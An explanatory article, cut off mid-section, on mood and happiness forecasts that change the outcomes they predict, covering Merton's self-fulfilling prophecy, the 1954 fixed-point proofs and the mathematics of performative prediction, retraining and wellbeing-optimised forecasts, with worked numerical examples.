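# Forecasts of happiness that change the happiness they forecast

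## What a happiness forecast is and how it can change the outcome

A happiness forecast is a statement about how someone will feel or how well they will think their life is going. People make such forecasts about themselves and each other all the time. Since the 2010s, researchers have also built software that makes them from short questionnaires and data from phones and wristbands.

An app might ask a user about her mood five times a day for two weeks, then show her a forecast on Tuesday evening that her mood will be low on Wednesday. The forecast may come true for reasons unrelated to her reading it. For example, she may have slept badly, and her low days tend to follow bad nights. But reading it can also change how she feels and what she does. She may feel flat because she expects to, cancel a dinner, or ring a friend she would not otherwise have rung. If her therapist also receives the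 forecast, the therapist may call her. When she rates her mood at noon on Wednesday, she may enter 4 when she would otherwise have entered 5. Predictions about people can alter what they do, unlike predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit, as the sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

### What the forecasts predict, and how well

"Happiness" covers more than one quantity. Experienced mood is how a person feels when asked. Researchers usually measure it by prompting people on their phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The two can differ, since a new parent may be tired and irritable at most prompts and still give her life an 8. Clinicians often want to forecast risk instead, meaning the probability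 that a patient's depression will return or that the patient will reach a crisis over a period of weeks or months.

How far ahead a system forecasts and what data it uses depend on what it predicts. In *Forecasting stress transitions using ecological momentary assessment data and machine learning*, Van der Linden, Burychka and colleagues (2026) look only a few hours ahead, to the next prompt, and their models need little more than a person's earlier stress ratings. Most mood systems forecast the next day, and some the coming week. *Multitask Learning for Mental Health* describes a model that uses electronic health records to predict mental health crises over 28 days. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.797, which means that, given a random case that ended in crisis and a random case that did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk about 80% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.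 None of these systems forecasts life satisfaction.

Much of the early work came from Rosalind Picard's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From 2013 the group followed 300 students, 50 each semester, for 30 days each. Wristbands recorded movement, light, temperature and skin conductance; phones logged calls, texts, location and screen use; and the students filled in surveys twice a day. In *Personalized Multitask Learning for Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Stress, and Health*, Taylor, Jaques and colleagues (2017) argued that a single model for everybody predicts poorly because people differ so much, and trained models that fit each person while still learning from the rest. In 2018 Scientific American's *Happy, with a 20 Percent Chance of Sadness* reported that the group's next-day forecasts were around 80% accurate after seven days of monitoring, and that large changes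 in wellbeing were easier to predict than slight ones. A later paper, *Objective Prediction of Next-Day’s Affect Using Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Data*, gives Taylor and colleagues' accuracy as only 65.8% for mood and 67.9% for stress, so the 80% figure is probably optimistic.

Louis-Philippe Morency, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic doubt in the same Scientific American article. Tomorrow's mood is often similar to today's, so a model may score well by picking up this spillover without predicting any change in mood.

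His doubt bears on a recent pilot at Northeastern University, described in Northeastern Global News' *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (2026). The psychologist Joshua Curtiss asked 34 people with diagnosed emotional disorders to rate their contentedness, cheerfulness, sadness and anxiousness on a seven-point scale, five times a day for two weeks. He then fitted about half a dozen kinds of model to each person, from the person's own average up to a neural network, and compared them with the average response of the whole group. The personal models predicted better about a day ahead. The result is preliminary, and the article gives no error figures. The group average is also easy to beat, because a model can do so just by accounting for the fact that some participants are usually sadder than others. Curtiss thinks one or two weeks is a realistic horizon, since no model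 can predict that someone will get bad news from a doctor two months from now.

Where error figures exist, the gains over simple guesses are modest. *Sequence Multi-task Learning to Forecast Mental Wellbeing from Sparse Self-reported Data* (Spathis, Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) used 177,111 mood reports from 566 users of a phone app. Its forecasts, on a grid from 0 to 1, were off by about 0.14 for the next day and 0.16 for seven days ahead. The pleasantness ratings had a standard deviation of 0.17, so always guessing the average would not have been much worse. *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression*, a systematic review, lists a model that forecast next-day depressive symptoms for 65 people about 12% better than its baseline.

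The stress study shows most clearly how useful an alert would be. Van der Linden and colleagues had usable data from 1,958 people in eight European countries. They counted stress as "elevated" when it rose above the person's median for the past seven days, and tried to predict jumps from normal to elevated at the next prompt. For nearly half the ratings, that median was 1 out of 7, so a 2 already counted as elevated. The model's area under the curve was 0.70. It caught 38% of the real jumps, and 34% of the jumps it predicted took place. Jumps followed about 19% of the prompts, so the chance of a jump would be roughly one in three after an alert, compared with one in five overall. Raw accuracy is a poor measure here because a rule that always predicts "no change" was right 81% of the time, while the model was right 74% of the time.

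On those numbers, two in three alerts would go to somebody whose stress was not about to rise. Van der Linden and colleagues fitted their models to ratings they had already collected and triggered no interventions, so alerts could not have affected the people in the study. The same figures may not hold once an app begins to send alerts.

### Four channels from forecast to outcome

A forecast can change the outcome most directly through expectation, because a person who expects a bad day may experience the same day as worse. The nearest well-studied case is the placebo response, which Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, treats as a self-fulfilling belief within a single person. A patient who believes that a treatment relieves pain feels less pain because of that belief. Researchers can isolate the effect by giving two groups the real painkiller through a drip and telling only one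 group that they are receiving it. The difference in pain between the groups is then due to belief. A mood app could copy this design by computing forecasts for all its users and showing them to half. Barbara Fredrickson, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Scientific American that people would probably give negative forecasts a great deal of attention, and that for some this could start a damaging "tailspin". She was expressing a worry, not reporting a finding, and there is little direct evidence on the size of such effects.

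People also act on what they expect. Curtiss hopes that a "heads up" would let users take up a helpful habit or drop a harmful one in time to offset a predicted low mood. But expecting a bad outcome can also help cause it. In Merton's example, a student who is sure he will fail worries instead of studying, and fails. Even a sensible response can make some people feel worse. In one of Picard's experiments, one cluster of students who talked with friends before going to sleep had brighter moods the next day, while another cluster who did the same had darker ones. If an app warned both groups of a low mood and so prompted them to call friends, its forecast would become less accurate for the first group and more accurate for the second.

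The forecast may also go to somebody else or trigger an automatic response, so the person need not see it. Matthew Nock and Evan Kleiman at Harvard worked with 150 patients whose phones started exercises in reappraising negative thoughts whenever a wrist monitor picked up signals that predict suicidal thinking. Nock did not know whether to send an ambulance, contact the doctor, or do nothing more. Medicine has better-documented examples, though not about happiness. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. The other predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Third parties may also use forecasts for their own ends. Picard worried about advertisers using predicted moods to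 target people and insurers using them to set prices.

Finally, a forecast can change what people report without changing how they feel. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra care and therefore exaggerates their symptoms at the discharge interview, distorting the information that goes into the prediction. The problem is worse with mood apps, because today's rating is both the outcome of yesterday's forecast and an input to tomorrow's. The distortion can also be unintentional, as when a user who feels neither good nor bad chooses a 4 because the app forecast a 4 the night before. Users may also not answer at all. Spathis and colleagues found that people who used their app for 45 consecutive days or more sent in fewer than half of the requested reports, and they suggest that silence may mean boredom but may also be a sign of illness.

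Any of these channels could lower a person's rating after a gloomy forecast, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. The difference matters a good deal, because in the last case the person is no less happy.

### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and performative

Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. In Merton's definition, the prophecy must be false at first and must cause behaviour that makes it true. He saw that the outcome then misleads everybody, because the prophet can cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. He called this a "reign of error". In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

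Biggs narrows the definition by adding that at least some of those involved must misunderstand what happened and think the belief merely reflected the facts. A user who knows that the forecast spoiled her Wednesday would fall outside his definition. He also broadens it by no longer requiring the belief to be false at the start, since it can be hard to say what the facts were before anybody acted on the belief. His test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

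A forecast of mood is self-fulfilling if it moves mood towards the forecast value, and self-defeating if it moves mood away from that value. These terms apply whether or not anyone understands the process, and they don't imply that the forecast ends up exactly right or completely wrong.

Machine learning has a wider term, performative prediction, for a prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak trace it to Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model the developer chooses. The performative setting replaces that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. After a month with a mood model that warns often, users would give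 different ratings than the same users would after a month with one that hardly ever warns. A developer who later refits the model to those ratings is partly fitting it to its own effects.

### A running example

A one-line version of the distribution map is enough to show what is at stake. Let p be the forecast on a scale from 0 to 10 and y the mood that results:

y = 6 + b(p − 6)

The 6 is the mood this user would have had on Wednesday with no forecast. The response slope, b, is how much her mood changes when the forecast rises by one point. If b is zero, her mood is 6 whatever the app predicts. The forecast is self-fulfilling if b is positive and self-defeating if b is negative.

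Suppose the app forecasts a 4, two points below what would have happened anyway.

- With b = 0.5, y = 6 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 5. The forecast has dragged her down by a point.
- With b = −0.5, y = 6 − 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 7. The warning has led her, or somebody around her, to do something that left her a point better off.

The formula simplifies by combining all four channels into one number and assuming that a forecast two points too high changes mood as much as one two points too low. Fredrickson's remark about negative forecasts gives some reason to doubt that assumption. People will also have different slopes. If one user has b = 0.5 and another has b = −0.5, and both get a forecast of 4, their moods average 6, the same as if the app had given no forecast, so anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the forecasts had no effect.

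Showing a forecast also changes its error. If the app had computed its forecast of 4 without showing it to anyone, it would have missed by two points. The same forecast misses by one point when shown to the user with the positive slope, and by three when shown to the user with the negative slope. In general the error is (1 − b)(p − 6), so showing a forecast reduces its error if it is self-fulfilling and increases it if it is self-defeating. A developer who scored the app only against what happened would therefore rate it highest for the user it made less happy.

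People disagree about what a forecaster should aim at when its forecast is one of the causes of the user's mood. Some would look for a forecast that matches the mood it produces. Others would choose the forecast that leaves the user happiest, whether or not it is accurate. A third group would report the 6 that she would have had without any forecast, and a fourth would not let machines act on forecasts of happiness at all.

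## First view: the forecast should match the happiness it produces

The oldest answer is that a forecast should come true. Its supporters accept that showing a forecast changes the outcome, so they look for the forecast that is still right after people react to it.

The first argument for this view is that people use forecasts to plan. Suppose the woman in the running example will go to a dinner on Wednesday if she expects her mood to be a 5, but not if she expects a 4. With a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 4 leaves her at 5, so she stays home because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Similarly, if her therapist is choosing which of forty patients to call first, he wants to know how each will feel in the coming week, when all forty will have read their forecasts.

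Accuracy is also easy to check, because anyone who has the forecasts and the ratings can compare them without trusting the developer's motives or agreeing on how happy a user ought to be. People may also stop paying attention to forecasts that are repeatedly wrong. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) mention a model in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust and so change how they respond to later ones.

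A forecast that comes true does not mislead anyone about what will happen, but it can mislead them about why, as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the proofs of 1954

A forecast of this kind may not exist. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not be valid. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought that any authoritative, widely read forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. If the forecaster allowed for this and published a corrected figure, people would react to that figure too. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. Holmes plans to get off early because Moriarty will expect him at the last stop, but Moriarty can anticipate this plan, Holmes can anticipate that he will, and so on without end.

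Two papers replied in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon, working separately, studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or loser (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the prediction.

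A graph can illustrate the argument, with the forecast from 0 to 10 on the horizontal axis and the resulting mood from 0 to 10 on the vertical axis. Forecast and mood are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows how one user's mood responds to each forecast. A forecast of 0 might leave her at 3, and a forecast of 10 might leave her at 5 because the day disappoints her. The curve would then start above the diagonal and end below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must cross the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that crossing comes true.

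The curve could start and end at other heights, but mood ranges from 0 to 10, so the curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it. If it starts or ends exactly on the diagonal, the forecast at that end comes true. Otherwise it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and by the intermediate value theorem a continuous curve must cross the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several numbers, such as a joint forecast of mood, stress and sleep.

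Morgenstern was right that each correction provokes a new reaction, but he missed that there can be a forecast needing no correction. In the running example, that forecast is 6, because it produces a mood of 6 whatever the slope.

John Muth built on these proofs in 1961 when he proposed rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations are right on average. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Modigliani and Simon were both critical of that theory. Some writers, including Richard Henshel, think the proofs' result hardly ever applies because continuous reactions are socially unrealistic.

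The criticism has some force for mood apps, because responses to a forecast can have a threshold. Suppose the app shares the woman's forecasts with a friend, who rings her whenever the forecast is below 5. Her mood is 7 if he rings and 4 if he doesn't. The curve then jumps from 7 to 4 at a forecast of 5, passing over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast comes true. Whole-number ratings aren't a problem in themselves, because a user's average rating can still vary smoothly.

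Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a market under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for mood.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the 1954 proofs don't give a method for finding it. A forecaster who knew how much happiness each possible forecast would produce could pick the one that matches its outcome, but a developer sees only the outcomes of forecasts the app has already shown.

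### Stable points and retraining

In practice, developers refit the model when its predictions drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, examines where repeated refitting leads.

Their starting point is the loss, written ℓ(z; θ), which is the penalty that a model with parameters θ incurs on a single case z. A case consists of what the model knows about a person and what then happened to them. For a mood forecast the loss could be the squared error, so that a miss of two points costs 4. Because the cases come from the distribution map D(θ), the quantity of interest is the performative risk:

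PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice, because the model both makes the predictions and helps to produce the outcomes against which the developer scores them. The performative optimum, θ_PO, is the model with the lowest performative risk.

A stable point, θ_PS, meets a different condition. It is the model with the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

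θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_PS)

In this formula the data stay fixed while the candidate models vary. A developer who deploys a stable model, collects new ratings and refits will get the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even though another model might do better on the data it would produce.

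Stability has the practical advantage of being easier to check, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains. A developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data from that model, but to check whether it is the performative optimum, she would have to know how every other possible model would do once people had reacted to it.

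A stable point generalises the crossing on the diagonal, but it guarantees only that the model has the best available fit to the happiness it produces, and that fit may be poor. The economists considered one public forecast of one number, whereas a mood app uses a single set of parameters to make a separate forecast for each user. If the model can't distinguish two users whose moods will be 4 and 8, its best fit is 6 for both. If neither user reacts to the forecast, that model is stable, but it is still two points out for each of them.

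Perdomo and colleagues call retraining "repeated risk minimisation". Starting from some model θ₀, the developer deploys it, collects the data, fits the next model, and repeats:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_t)

In the running example, the model is a single number, p. With squared error, the best fit is the average mood observed, so retraining sets the next forecast equal to the last outcome.

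| | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| After 1 refit | 5 | 7 | 7.2 |
| After 2 refits | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.56 |
| After 3 refits | 5.75 | 6.25 | 7.73 |
| After 4 refits | 5.88 | 5.88 | 3.93 |

With b = 0.5 the forecasts climb towards 6, and the gap halves with each refit. With b = −0.5 the gap also halves, but the forecasts alternate above and below 6. With b = −1.2 the error grows with each refit, from 2.2 points for the first forecast to 2.6 for the second and 3.2 for the third. A developer who saw these errors might think that her users' moods had become more volatile, and retrain more often. If mood can't go above 10, the forecasts end up alternating between 10 and 1.2.

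A forecast of 6 would have come true in all three cases. In the third, retraining can't find it.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper gives a condition under which retraining does find a stable point. It depends on three quantities.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much people's data can change when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between the two distributions is the "earth mover's distance", which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the cases in one to turn it into the other. In the running example ε is the size of b without its sign, because a forecast one point higher shifts everyone's mood by that amount.
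- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is large, the data pin down the best fit firmly.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how fast its gradient can change when the data or the parameters change. The gradient is the slope that a fitting procedure follows downhill.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model.

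Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, shifting the data by one unit changes the gradient by at most β, and changing the gradient by one unit moves the best fit by at most 1/γ. So if two models differ by one unit, the models fitted to the data they produce differ by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each refit brings the model closer to the stable point, and after k refits the remaining gap is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original one.

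For squared error in the running example, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Retraining converges if a one-point change in the forecast moves mood by less than one point in either direction. Starting from 4, retraining takes five refits to get within a tenth of a point of 6 if the slope is 0.5, but 29 if the slope is 0.9. For a team that refits monthly, 29 refits take almost two and a half years.

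The limit can't be relaxed in general. Perdomo and colleagues show this with squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ. If ε is above 1, the forecasts diverge, and if ε is 1, there is no stable point. They also construct cases in which retraining fails, however small ε is, because the loss lacks one of the other two properties.

They then tried retraining on a credit-scoring simulator built from the records of 18,357 people. Simulated loan applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and kept fluctuating when they reacted strongly. Only the weakest reaction tested satisfied ε < γ/β, so retraining can settle in some cases the theorem doesn't cover. But a formula determined the applicants' reactions, so the simulation is no evidence of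 how real people respond.

It can also help if the developer takes one step towards the best fit at each update instead of going all the way, which the paper calls repeated gradient descent. In the running example with b = −1.2, moving the forecast only halfway to the latest outcome takes it from 5 to 6.1 and then to 5.99. But the paper's general guarantee for this method covers a narrower range of sensitivities than its guarantee for full retraining. Smaller steps also don't help if b is above 1. With b = 1.2, a forecast of 5 produces an outcome of 4.8, so any step towards that outcome moves the forecast further from 6.

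There are two reasons for caution in applying the theorem to a mood app. First, it assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. With finite samples, the guarantee requires ε to be below half of γ/β, which the running example's slope of 0.5 would just miss, and the number of cases needed per round grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded about each person. Second, the distribution map depends only on the current model, so the same model must produce the same outcomes whenever the developer deploys it. A user who has read gloomy forecasts for six months may not react like one who has just installed the app. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the population changes gradually and retraining still converges under a modified condition.

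The third reason is the one I'd weigh most heavily here.

The sensitivity bound has to hold everywhere, so a single threshold breaks it. If the woman's friend calls when the forecast is 4.9 but not when it is 5, a difference of a tenth of a point in the forecast changes her mood by three points. Her mood changes by the same amount however close the two forecasts on either side of the threshold are, so no finite ε is large enough. Retraining then moves the forecast back and forth between 4 and 7 for as long as it continues.

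### Why the smallest error can make forecasts gloomier

In the running example, the stable point and the performative optimum are both 6. In general they differ, and someone who wants accurate forecasts has to choose between them. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, an example that translates easily into good and bad weeks.

Let X be +1 for people who have just had a good week and −1 for people who have just had a bad one, with equally many of each. The app forecasts the chance that next week will be good as

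forecast = 1/2 + θX

so θ measures how far the app departs from telling everybody 50%. The true chance is

chance = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the natural tendency of good weeks to follow good weeks, and ε is the share of the forecast's departure from 50% that is added to people's actual chance of a good week. In this example, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. If the app showed everybody 50%, then 60% of people would have a good week after a good one, and 40% would after a bad one.

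At the stable point the forecast equals the chance, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125

After a bad week, people see a forecast that gives them a 37.5% chance of a good week, and 37.5% of them go on to have one. Retraining approaches this forecast quickly, moving θ from 0.1 to 0.12 and then to 0.124.

To find the performative optimum, write a = μ + εθ for the true departure from 50%. The average squared error has two parts. One is the mismatch between forecast and chance, (a − θ)². The other is the scatter that remains even when the stated chance is exactly right, because each week turns out either good or bad. This scatter is the chance multiplied by one minus the chance, or 1/4 − a². Adding the two and substituting for a gives

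PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.167

Now people who have had a bad week see a forecast of 33.3%, and 36.7% of them have a good week. The forecast is lower than before and no longer matches the outcome, which is also slightly worse. Yet the average squared error has fallen from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

It falls because outcomes are easier to predict when their chance is further from 50%. Scatter is greatest at 50% and shrinks as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. By exaggerating, the app pushes this group a little further from 50%, which reduces scatter (by about 0.0022) more than it adds mismatch (about 0.0011). The app exaggerates in the other direction for people who have had a good week. They see 66.7% instead of 62.5%, and 63.3% of them have another good week. The overall share of good weeks stays at 50%, but the gap between the two groups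 widens.

A self-defeating response doesn't remove the incentive. With ε = −0.2, the stable forecast after a bad week is 41.7%, and 41.7% of people then have a good week. The error-minimising forecast is higher, at 42.9%. It reassures people, so fewer of them try to improve their week and only 41.4% have a good one, which is again further from 50%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower a model's performative risk. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In this example the gain comes entirely from steering. On data gathered under the stable model, the performative optimum has a larger error than the stable model (0.2361 against 0.2344), and its error is lower only after people have reacted to it.

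So "accurate" can mean two things, and the argument from planning supports only one of them. A person who reads 33.3% and belongs to a group with a 36.7% chance has been misinformed, however good the app's average score. The first view is best understood as asking for a stable point, a forecast that comes true once people have read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) makes a related case for procedures that hold the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast, as retraining does. Such procedures lead to honest predictions. Where several forecasts would come true, the one they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on any goal. The paper suggests this could make an AI model safer, but it also means nothing steers the process away from a forecast that comes true and leaves people miserable.

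The practical difference between the two targets is often small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum. Here L limits how fast the loss can change with the data, ε limits how much the data can shift when the forecast changes, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. If people hardly react to the forecast, ε is small and the two targets almost coincide. If they react strongly, the bound is too loose to be informative.

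### Calibrated forecasts without smooth responses

Thresholds remained a problem for all of this work, and they are common. In some American schools, counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasts can be calibrated even when there are thresholds, if the forecaster can randomise.

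No single forecast comes true for the woman, but randomising can make her forecasts match her mood on average. Suppose the app shows 4.99 on a third of evenings, chosen at random, and 5.01 on the rest. When it shows 4.99, her friend rings and her mood the next day is 7. When it shows 5.01, her friend doesn't ring and her mood is 4. Her average mood is 5, and her average forecast is very close to 5.

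Perdomo's method finds such mixtures without knowing how people respond. It uses algorithms from online prediction, a game in which a forecaster commits to a rule and an opponent then picks the outcome, knowing the forecast. Some of these algorithms stay calibrated in the long run against any opponent, even one trying to make them fail. Real users can't be harder to predict than such an opponent, so the guarantee also holds for them, however abruptly they react.

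One such algorithm is K29. For each forecast it might make today, it adds up its past misses (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble today's in both the person's features and the forecast shown. If the total is positive even for the highest possible forecast, it gives the highest forecast. If the total is negative even for the lowest, it gives the lowest. Otherwise it searches for a forecast that makes the total zero. After n rounds, the developer keeps all n rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new user.

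The developer can also require forecasts to be right on average within particular groups, such as students, people who sleep badly, and people over 60, and the method limits the error on all these checks at once. Over n rounds, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as in ordinary statistics, where predictions don't affect outcomes. With ten checks and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound is still about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 10,000 rounds, and about 0.012 after a million. Because each check averages over all users, the error within a group that makes up a tenth of them could be ten times as large. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much smaller.

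The theorem answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 proofs did, since it gives a way to find the forecasts and doesn't need continuity. But it assumes that forecasts, though they may change outcomes, don't change the features the model predicts from. That is reasonable for a model that predicts heart disease from age and smoking history. Mood apps violate the assumption because they predict tomorrow's rating largely from today's, which yesterday's forecast may have changed.

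Calibration on average also guarantees little about the accuracy of any one person's forecasts. The woman with the attentive friend sees a forecast of about 5 every evening, but her mood is never 5. Perdomo notes that somebody who looked only at the averages might think the forecasts had no influence on the data and the app was just a great predictor.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a small error. Perdomo constructs a case in which people told that their chance of a good outcome is p have a chance one percentage point higher if p is at most 50%, and one point lower if p is above 50%. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is calibrated, and passes every check that doesn't depend on that tiny difference. But it gives everybody almost the same forecast, so it explains none of the variation between them, and its performative risk is about 0.25,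 the worst possible in this case. Telling everybody 0% or telling everybody 100% would cut the risk to 0.01, but 1% of people would have a good outcome in the first case and 99% in the second.

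## Second view: the forecast should be chosen for the happiness it produces

In Perdomo's last example, 99% of people do well after one forecast and 1% do well after another, but squared error gives no reason to prefer the first. Supporters of the second view think a developer should choose the first, and should choose every forecast for the happiness it produces. People build wellbeing forecasts to improve wellbeing, so a developer who ignores how a forecast affects its reader wastes the forecast's main use.

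Judging these forecasts by accuracy can also penalise those that lead to better outcomes. Kim and Perdomo point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023) that graduation forecasts look wrong if schools use them to choose which students to help and the help works.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an abstract example in which the most accurate forecast leads to a low outcome. The average outcome always equals the forecast, and outcomes vary more when the forecast is higher. Every model is therefore a stable point, meaning that retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. The squared error is smallest for a forecast of zero, because outcomes don't vary there. If the outcome were happiness, a developer would get the best accuracy score by forecasting none, and her users would then have none.

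### Changing the loss

The performative risk is still the average loss on the outcomes that the model produces, but the loss is now −y instead of (y − p)². The model with the lowest risk is therefore the one that produces the highest average mood. (Kim and Perdomo use 1 − y for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, which ranks models the same way.) The forecast p no longer appears in the loss and matters only through its effect on y, so the wellbeing-maximising forecast need not be accurate.

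In the running example, mood y is a linear function of the forecast p, y = 6 + b(p − 6), so the forecast that produces the most happiness is always at one end of the scale. A developer can also aim for both accuracy and happiness, for example by minimizing the loss (y − p)² − y.

| Loss | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (y − p)² | forecast 6, mood 6 | forecast 6, mood 6 |
| (y − p)² − y | forecast 7, mood 6.5 | forecast 5.89, mood 6.06 |
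| −y | forecast 10, mood 8 | forecast 0, mood 9 |

With b = 0.5, a forecast of 10 is wrong by 2 but leaves the woman at 8, compared with 6 for the honest forecast. With b = −0.5, she is happiest if the app predicts complete misery every evening, a forecast that is wrong by 9. Few people would keep using such an app, even if it made them happier.

The combined loss, (y − p)² − λy, puts a weight λ on happiness and gives a more moderate answer. It raises the best forecast for the woman with b = 0.5 by λ points, until the forecast reaches 10. The developer has to choose λ, and she can't learn from the data how many points of error a point of happiness is worth.

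Ordinary retraining can find only one of these forecasts, the 6. It holds the observed moods fixed, so the term −λy is the same for every model. Miller and colleagues show that adding a term of this kind never moves the stable points. A bank that wanted accurate predictions and fewer defaults could include both aims in its loss, but however long it retrained, it would end up with the same model as if it had included only accuracy.

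### Estimating how people respond

A developer who chooses a forecast for its effect needs to know the effects of forecasts she has never shown. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method in which she first estimates how people respond to forecasts, then uses that estimate to optimise what she shows.

They work it out for cases in which the data are a base value plus a shift proportional to the model's parameters, z = z₀ + μθ. The developer deploys a series of randomly drawn models and estimates μ by fitting a straight line to the results. She then deploys a model with all its parameters at zero to observe the base values. With these, she can simulate the outcomes of any model and pick the best one without deploying it first.

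The developer needs the random models to estimate b. Suppose an app is always honest, and one user is heading for a 4 and another for an 8. It forecasts 4 and 8, and their moods turn out to be 4 and 8. The developer would see the same ratings if b were 0.5, zero or −0.5, because an honest forecast in this model doesn't change the mood a user was already heading for. If she drew a line through the two points, she would find a slope of 1 and might wrongly conclude that her forecasts had a very large effect on mood.

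Suppose the app shows a 4 to a random half of its users and an 8 to the other half, and both groups would average 6 without the app. If their moods average 5 and 7, the slope is (7 − 5)/(8 − 4) = 0.5. Measuring the slope this way gives the half shown a 4 a worse day, on average, than they would have had without the app.

The trial needn't be large. If ratings scatter as widely as in Spathis and colleagues' phone-app study, by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, 200 independent ratings would be enough to estimate the average slope to within about 0.12. But estimating one user's slope that precisely would require giving her arbitrary forecasts on 200 evenings, and she would probably stop believing them long before the end.

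When the straight-line assumption holds, the two-stage method needs a number of cases proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk, where d is the number of parameters in the model. Trial-and-error methods, which try small random changes and keep the improvements, need a number proportional to d²/Δ². For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a thousand cases against a million. On the credit-scoring simulator, with weak reactions, the two-stage method settled after a few thousand cases, while the trial-and-error method had not fully settled after a million.

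Assuming a straight-line relationship between forecast and happiness is bold for a mood app. The developer tested forecasts of 4 and 8, but minimizing the loss −y leads her to forecast 10, where she has no data. A user who half believes an 8 may not believe a 10 at all. Miller and colleagues' efficiency result also requires a strongly convex loss, which −y is not.

### One predictor for many objectives

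A single estimated slope hides opposite reactions, because they cancel out in the average. Kim and Perdomo's method can handle them. It applies to outcome performativity, their term for the special case in which a forecast can change a person's outcome but not the features used to predict it. A student's graduation forecast may affect whether she graduates, but it can't change her past test scores. In their model, a person with features x comes from a fixed population, the system chooses a forecast or decision ŷ, and a good outcome follows with probability p\*(x, ŷ). Kim and Perdomo place no restriction on the shape of p\*, so it can include both thresholds and opposite reactions.

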